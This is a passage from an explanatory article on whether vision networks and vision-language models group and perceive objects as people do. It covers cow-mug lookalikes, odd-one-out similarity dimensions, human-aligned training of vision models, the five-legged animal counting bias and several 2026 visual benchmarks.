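| Lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Animals and objects, no lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |

A network trained to class lookalikes with animals predictably does so, but the approaches that failed to produce this bias are more informative. Teaching a network the general difference between animals and objects did not produce it, and neither did training on faces and bodies. The bias was also absent in networks that relied more on shape than texture, those with feedback connections, those trained on more natural categories, and those trained with language.

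A stronger shape bias did not change the networks' grouping, which suggests that reliance on texture does not explain it. Texture was an obvious candidate because a ceramic cow has the texture of a mug and roughly the shape of a cow, so a network that goes by texture should group it with mugs. Feedback connections did not produce the human grouping either, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the human bias appears early, before later stages of vision have had much time to send signals back.

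The network trained to group lookalikes with animals also matched the human brain better than the others, although not closely. In the front part of the object-recognition region, its similarities between images had a correlation of 0.18 with the brain's, compared with 0.08 for the network trained only on ImageNet. This makes learning a plausible source of the bias in people, but the experiment can't rule out that they are born with it, since they may not need the special training that the network did.

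### Does the visual cortex respond specially to food?

The evidence for food is newer than the evidence for animals. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identified two brain regions that respond selectively to pictures of food. It used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. The large number helps because foods look so different from one another that a small set of pictures might not show what they have in common.

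If people have brain regions for food as well as for animals, a mistake between the two would cross a boundary that is built into human vision. But a region that responds more strongly to food doesn't necessarily respond to food as such. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* suggests instead that the region responds to things people pick up and use on themselves in familiar ways. By that explanation, a muffin would have more in common with a fork than with a bowl of soup. The paper notes that three recent studies of food, all based on the same set of scans, reported no regions selective for tools, although the photographs included scissors and cutlery. One study suggested that this was because it had looked at the underside of the brain, while responses to tools are often clearest towards the side.

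Colour and texture might also explain the response. If photographs of food tend to share certain colours and surfaces, a region that responds to those would seem to respond to food. Because foods vary, a single colour or texture probably isn't the whole explanation, but several together could still account for much of the response.

*Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes an experiment by Long and colleagues, who scrambled pictures of animals and objects so that people could no longer recognize them. The scrambling kept the local texture and rough form. The scrambled pictures still produced the same large-scale pattern in the visual cortex, with some areas responding more to animals and others more to objects. So at least part of what looks like a response to animals is a response to textures and rough forms that animals usually have.

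Meaning seems to play a part too. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) separated two properties of animals, how easily they can be recognised by their visual features and how far people see them as social beings with minds. Each property explained a different part of how this brain region arranges animals. The human division between animals and other things is therefore partly visual, so people's brains don't offer a purely conceptual standard for judging machines.

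### Choosing the odd one out

Experiments with cow mugs test one division at a time. To compare how people and networks group things more generally, researchers use the odd-one-out task, in which they show three pictures and ask which is least like the other two. The choice also shows which two seem most alike, and this depends on the third picture. A chihuahua and a goldfish go together if the third picture is a muffin, but probably not if it is a papillon, another small dog.

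The best-known collection of such choices uses photographs of 1,854 objects from a database called THINGS. Those objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, which is too many to test, so researchers collected 4.7 million usable answers from more than 12,000 people online. These cover about 0.44% of the possible sets.

A program uses the answers to work out a list of numbers for each object. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and a high number means that the object has a lot of whatever the dimension stands for. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they predict people's choices as well as possible. It keeps most of the numbers at or near zero and allows none below zero, so that only a few dimensions are important for each object. Nobody tells the program what the dimensions should be, so people name them afterwards by looking at the objects with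 the highest numbers on each.

To predict a choice, the program multiplies two objects' numbers dimension by dimension, adds up the products to get their similarity, and applies a softmax to the three similarities. Suppose there are only three dimensions, "animal", "food" and "tan":

| | Observer who goes by meaning | Observer who goes by looks |
|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| Goldfish | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
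| Muffin | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

For the first observer, the chihuahua and the goldfish have a similarity of 2 × 2 = 4, the chihuahua and the muffin 1, and the goldfish and the muffin 0. The softmax converts these similarities into a 94% chance that the muffin is the odd one out. For the second observer, the similarities are 1, 4 and 0 in the same order, so the goldfish has a 94% chance of being the odd one out. The two observers use the same dimensions but weight them differently.

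### Do networks go by looks or by meaning?

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied this method to people and to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network can't answer questions, so the researchers calculated its choices from its representations in the layer just before the final scores. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they found the two with the most similar representations and counted the third as the odd one out.

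The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Some of the network's dimensions were about meaning, such as food or technology, and others were about looks, such as green, round or stringy. Two experts classed each dimension as mainly about meaning, mainly about looks, or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while far more of the network's were about looks or were mixed. The same tendency appeared in four other networks and in a check that used a language program instead of the experts.

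The network's dimensions only approximated the human dimensions with similar names, and they applied less consistently to pictures that had the named property.

This finding need not contradict the experiment with the cow mugs, in which a very similar network grouped things by what they were, because the two studies define "looks" differently. Bracci and colleagues asked whether a thing looks like an animal, which depends on eyes, limbs and a face. Mahner and colleagues counted any visual property, including colour and roundness. A network that uses colour, surface and outline could therefore group a cow mug with other mugs and still rely on looks much more than people do.

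Models that use language show the opposite tendency. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same 4.7 million sets of three objects. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs of the objects, while OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5, which couldn't process pictures, received their names and short descriptions. The researchers extracted 66 dimensions from each model's answers, the same number as in an earlier analysis of people's answers.

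Both models had dimensions for animals and for food, as people did. Of all their dimensions, 42 of Gemini's and 31 of ChatGPT's closely matched a human one. But people also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked. The models also divided some things into narrower groups than people did, such as vegetables and livestock. In one example, people based their choice on two of the things being red, while ChatGPT based its choice on which things were protective.

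To test how well the dimensions separated familiar categories, the researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to whichever of 18 categories had the most similar average. The assigned category was correct for 87% of objects using the human dimensions, 83% using ChatGPT's and 78% using Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance. ChatGPT, which received no pictures, separated the categories better than Gemini, which did, probably because the categories are based mostly on meaning, and a text description already contains much of that meaning.

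For vision-language models, the answers may also depend more on the language part than on the part that processes pictures. Du and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL, an open model whose internal numbers they could read. Similarities based on its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, compared with only 0.42 for those based on its picture representations. A model can therefore group a dog with a fish when asked, even if its picture representations don't place them close together.

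The models in this study are old, and newer ones may use visual properties more as people do. Still, whether a neural network relies on looks or meaning depends on its type. Classifiers rely on looks more than people do, while these language models relied on them less.

### Moving lizards away from fruit

If ordinary training doesn't teach a network how categories relate, researchers can add that information afterwards. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this for several kinds of vision model in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Google DeepMind (2025), where some of the researchers work, gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of car models but may miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common.

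The researchers first measured the problem. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of set. Some contained things from broadly different categories, some contained things from a single category, and some tested the boundary between two categories. They then compared the models' choices with the majority's. Guessing would be right a third of the time:

| Type of set | Agreement among people | Models before adjustment | Models after adjustment |
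|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Things of one kind | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary between kinds | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

Before adjustment, the best classifiers were as good as people at finding the boundary between categories. But when the items were broadly different, one vision transformer scored 36%, hardly better than guessing. One would expect this from the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for separating categories but not for placing related ones near each other.

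The adjustment had three stages:

1. The researchers took a large model trained on pictures and captions and adjusted its representations to predict people's choices on the THINGS photographs. The adjustment multiplies each representation by a table of weights and adds a constant. An extra penalty discouraged large distortions, so that things the model already placed close together would mostly stay close.
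2. They used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet's photographs into clusters. They then drew many sets of three, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to choose each picture as the odd one out.
3. They trained other models, the "students", to give the same probabilities, with another penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

Human answers are expensive to collect, so the teacher produced enough artificial ones to train the students. It matched people's choices on the THINGS photographs 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% limit set by disagreement among people.

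The students' penalty for each set of three is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for each possible choice and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the pictures show a chihuahua, a goldfish and a muffin, and the teacher gives the muffin a 90% chance of being the odd one out, the goldfish 7% and the chihuahua 3%. If a student gives them 30%, 60% and 10%, its penalty is 0.80. If it gives the same percentages as the teacher, its penalty is 0. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, this penalty depends on how the pictures relate to one another, so training changes a student that places a dog too close to a muffin.

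In the unadjusted vision transformer, representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the adjustment, they were close to those of other animals and further from those of the fruit. The adjustment generally moved representations of the same broad kind of thing closer together and those of different kinds further apart.

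The adjusted models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. For sets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before adjustment and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterward. When an adjusted model and a comparison model disagreed, every person tested agreed more often with the adjusted one.

On broadly different things, the models scored above the 62% level of agreement among people, which is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. The higher scores don't make the models more human than people are, because a majority answer cancels out personal preferences and careless slips. A model that has learned the typical answer can therefore match the majority more often than any one person does.

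Two newer vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as or slightly better than the better unadjusted vision models, but substantially worse than the adjusted ones. Training with language therefore hadn't solved the problem by itself, at least in those models.

The adjustment also helped with ordinary classification. When the models learned from only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains make it more plausible that poorly arranged categories contribute to absurd answers. But accuracy measures only how often a model is right, so these results don't show whether the remaining mistakes became milder.

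Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats similarity as fixed, although people's judgements change with context and may differ between cultures. They also warn against copying human judgement too closely, because it has its own flaws. For example, people's arrangements of Bracci and colleagues' pictures partly followed resemblance to animals, while the networks' scores didn't, so a network trained to match people might move the cow mug closer to the cow.

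## Can a model name objects correctly and still see badly?

People do more than name the things they look at. Someone looking at a plate of muffins can also count them, say which is nearest the edge, and judge whether another would fit. An ImageNet classifier never has to do any of this, but a vision-language model does because its users can ask anything about a picture.

The best recent models name objects about as reliably as people, even in the photographs Hendrycks and colleagues collected to mislead classifiers. Most of the failures researchers have since documented involve counting, tracing, comparing, and judging positions and sizes.

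### Dogs with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) separated naming from counting. They had Google's Gemini generate pictures of familiar animals and add one leg to each. They kept the pictures in which the extra leg was clear, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had.

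On ordinary pictures, the models made no naming or counting mistakes. On the altered animals, they gave the correct number of legs only 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the usual number for that animal. They evidently recognised the animals at least well enough to give birds two legs and mammals four. People could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

The same thing happened with other familiar subjects, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The researchers altered this and five other illusions so that the well-known answer was wrong, and the models' accuracy fell from 78% to 24%. Telling models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy across all the tests by just 2 percentage points.

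These models are now old, but GPT-5, released later in 2025, also got only 4.8% of the leg counts right. Moondream-2B, a small model explicitly trained to count, got 74% right, so the failure is not inherent to vision-language models.

### How the right name can lead to the wrong number

A language model learns from text and pictures in which dogs nearly always have four legs. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 dogs in its training material have four legs and one has five, and the evidence in a picture fits a five-legged dog 100 times better than a four-legged one. The odds are 999 to 100, or about 10 to 1, in favour of four legs. If the evidence fitted a five-legged dog 10,000 times better, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of five.

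A network might not do this calculation, but training pushes its answers towards whatever is usually right, so it may need very clear evidence before it reports an exception.

A vision-language model can name an object correctly and then guess its details from the name. This resembles a classifier's reliance on usual backgrounds, such as answering "cow" for a green pasture. Both models use a pattern from their training pictures instead of examining the image closely, but the background can also lead the classifier to give the wrong name.

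Two other results from Vo and colleagues fit this explanation. Writing the subject's name at the top of the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Larger models also gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they had memorised more. The large version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, gave that answer 68% of the time, and the small version 53%.

The backgrounds also contributed to the errors. When the researchers removed the backgrounds, average accuracy across all their tests rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%.

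An expectation can also come from the picture itself. The researchers made grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. More than half of the models' wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. Gemini Pro may have made a similar mistake when it kept repeating an earlier row on the chihuahua-and-muffin grid.

Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, to find out where it loses information about an animal's extra leg. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using the numbers produced by the model's encoder, the part that processes the picture. The classifier was right 95% of the time, but the full model was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal.

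They concluded that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. The evidence is good but not decisive, because all the five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, and the simple classifier may have learned to detect traces of that editing instead of counting legs.

Poor perception goes unnoticed when the expected answer is right. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) gave models puzzles made of shapes and asked simple questions about what the pictures showed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had misperceived something in 29% of the puzzles it solved correctly.

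### Four tests from 2026

Newer models are much better at many things, but four tests published since July 2026 show that they still fail at visual tasks that people find easy.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a test that takes more than one quick look. Its 17 tasks include counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial view, following a rope through a tangle, and finding pieces of fabric with the same outline. A program drew each puzzle, so the researchers knew the exact answer, and an image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph.

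*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is about what people infer from a scene, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stopped running after a bus. It started with 3,466 questions about pictures and videos. Reviewers removed 85% of them, mainly because they could be answered by looking more closely or because the answer was a matter of opinion.

For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected short questions about counting, colour, text, direction and other visible properties. Three people had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds. The researchers also removed questions that models could answer without the picture.

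*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions, some with pictures, come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

| Test | Date | Questions | People | Best model |
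|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | July 2026 | 85 | 96.1% | GPT-5.5: 10.6% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 522 | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 53.6% |
| HumanSightBench | November 2026 | 2,876 | Three reviewers solved every question | GPT-6 Astra: 65.6% |
| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | 544 | Questions chosen to be easy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 92.4% |

All four of the best results came from OpenAI's models, but the scoring rules differ too much for a direct comparison. HumanSightBench counts a question as solved if any of three tries is right, so 65.6% is a generous figure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam. That exam's scoring is strict, because a group of questions counts only if the model gets every variant right on every repeat.

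The top five models on that exam got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% under the strict rule. Small error rates add up when every answer has to be right. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are unrelated, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time.

### Which abilities fail?

HumanSightBench gives the most detailed breakdown by ability. These are some of the scores for GPT-6 Astra and for all eight models tested:

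| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 10 | 90.0% | 10.0–90.0% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0% | 28.0–84.0% |
| Colour perception | 156 | 65.4% | 25.6–69.2% |
| Relative direction and viewpoint | 108 | 56.5% | 18.5–56.5% |
| Reading what a text says | 137 | 45.3% | 16.8–45.3% |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 4.6–27.5% |

Counting was the weakest ability on average. Even the best model solved only 36 of the 131 counting questions, with three tries at each. Its strongest ability in the table was basic recognition, which is the closest to naming, but the table has only ten basic recognition questions, too few to prove much. There may be so few because the researchers removed questions that models found too easy, which would include most questions about naming ordinary objects.

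Some of the counting questions aren't easy for people either. In one example, the model has to count the rings of a certain colour, and the answer is 106. To finish in 60 seconds, a person would have to count almost two rings a second. The models' answers were still far off, ranging from 16 to 171, and two models gave very different totals on different tries.

People also disagree about what to count. For *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties*, Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,080 counting questions with answers of ten or less. A second person answered them and agreed with the first on only 70%. People might disagree, for example, about whether a knife with a wooden handle is a metal object. After the researchers rewrote or replaced the unclear questions, the best of the 12 models in their main test still got fewer than 40% right.

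In Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They traced 53% to perception, 41% to a failure to infer something that the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. The perceptual errors were:

- misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20% of all failures)
- getting the direction that something faces wrong (12%)
- misjudging size or fit (12%)
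- treating things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space (9%)

The 20% means that models still misidentify things, although that group includes different kinds of mistake. The group was largest for questions about social roles, where a model can recognise a person correctly and still be wrong about who is in charge.

Models can still misname an animal when the picture hides it well. HumanSightBench includes a panda concealed in zigzag stripes, which four leading models called a cat, a tiger or a fox. Su and colleagues suggest that the models used local details, such as the shape of the ears, without combining them into the whole outline.

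### Patches, captions and a single look

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models can name things and still miss details. One is that most encoders cut a picture into patches and represent each patch with a single list of numbers. If a picture is 448 pixels wide and high and each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, the encoder starts with 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. A bird's leg 4 pixels wide takes up less than a third of a patch's width, so the same list has to represent the leg, the gap beside it and the grass behind.

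Kanade and Ganu found that models' representations of details became unstable when the details were about the size of a patch or smaller. This could explain some mistakes with thin lines and small text, but probably not the miscounted legs, because Vo and colleagues showed models the same pictures at three sizes and the size made little difference.

Another explanation is that many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, as CLIP does, and captions mostly name things. "A dog on a beach" describes a dog with five legs as well as one with four, and hardly any captions describe the path of a tangled rope. An encoder trained this way needs to represent "dog" to match pictures with captions, but it rarely needs to represent the number of legs.

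To support this, Su and colleagues cite an earlier test, MMVP, which identified visual patterns that widely used encoders represent poorly. But LLaVA-OneVision's encoder also learned from captions, and its output seemed to contain the leg count. If so, caption training alone can't explain that failure, because the language model also has to use what the encoder provides.

Zhang and colleagues propose that models fail because they take in a picture only once. People move their eyes around a picture, form a guess and look again to check it. In a typical vision-language model, the encoder processes the picture once, and the language model works from its output. The language model can still change how much weight it gives each patch of the picture as it writes, so the design doesn't rule out something like looking again.

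The errors on ActiveVision give this idea some support. Models tended to undercount the things in a picture, and the shortfall grew with the number of things, as if they had glanced at the picture instead of scanning it. When asked to find differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 almost always answered that there were none.

The line-tracing errors are harder to explain by the models' inability to look at an image again. On the tasks that required listing the points, colours or lines along a route, most models went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none listed a whole route correctly. If being unable to look again were the only problem, they should have got the first steps right and gone wrong later. These early errors suggest that the models also had trouble locating things.

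The comparison with people is also uneven, because the three people who took the test spent an average of 34 seconds on each picture and could look back as often as they liked. They would probably have done badly too if they had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, as in some experiments that compared people with classifiers.

Newer models may already be better at tracing lines than those tested in ActiveVision. GPT-6 Astra, released after those models, solved 21 of HumanSightBench's 25 line-tracing questions, although it had three tries and the lines may have been simpler than ActiveVision's.

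### Do more reasoning and image tools help?

Many models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this helped only a little on ActiveVision. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum increased the cost per question almost a hundredfold, while accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or two correct answers to nine.

On Humanity's Sixth Sense, more reasoning usually helped overall but made some answers worse. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at working out what had happened before a scene dropped by 14 points between one level of reasoning and the next. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

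Models improved more when Zhang and colleagues let three of them write and run programs to crop, enlarge and measure the pictures. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model, went from 3 to 43 correct answers out of 85, and GPT-5.5 went from 9 to 32. The models did best at comparing shapes, which a program can do by measuring them. Tracing remained difficult, and none of the three could count the loops in a tangle.

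Tools also bring new errors. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path, and the model accepted the impossible route even though the program had drawn it on the picture. Each question took the models 12 to 15 minutes, about 25 times as long as it took a person.

Guo and colleagues found similar gains when they gave four models tools for 388 of the study's questions. Total failures across the four models fell from 944 to 759. Errors caused by missing an important clue fell from 154 to 110, and misjudgements of size or fit fell from 137 to 105, but depth errors hardly changed, going from 102 to 101.

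People answered the same questions from the same flat pictures and were right 93% of the time, so the pictures must contain usable clues to depth, such as perspective and shadows. The models fail to use these clues even when they zoom in. The researchers explain that zooming in on a flat picture can't restore the lost third dimension, but this can't fully explain the models' errors.

Models don't always use the tools they have. In Vo and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini used its image tools for only 30% of the questions and usually just gave the expected answer.

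### Easy questions that models had already failed

The scores on these tests depend heavily on how researchers chose the questions. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail, a requirement they called "shock value".

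The filter was much weaker than the one for ImageNet-A, since one wrong answer from one model was enough for a question to be included. But like ImageNet-A, the exam can't be used to measure how often a model gets ordinary questions about pictures wrong. The best models' scores of 96% to 98% on these selected questions suggest that they make fewer mistakes on equally simple questions that nobody selected.

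The way questions were selected also affects the finding that 73% of the wrong answers were visual. If models had already mastered most easy text questions, the filter would have removed more of those and left a larger share of visual ones. The 73% is evidence that visual questions are harder only if they make up less than 73% of the exam. The smaller benefit from extra reasoning is better evidence that visual mistakes are a separate problem, because it comes from comparing the same models with and without that reasoning.

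HumanSightBench has a similar limitation. After people checked the questions, the researchers removed those that were too easy for models, but they didn't specify which models or what cutoff they used. The 27.5% for counting is therefore a score on hard cases, and doesn't mean that a user who asks GPT-6 Astra to count the muffins on a plate will get a wrong answer nearly three times out of four.

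The exam is better suited to measuring consistency. Given several attempts, the top five models solved every group of questions, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't always apply them. Someone who asks a single question may rarely notice the inconsistency. At an error rate of 3%, a company that uses a model to check 10,000 pictures would get about 300 wrong answers and need a way to find them.
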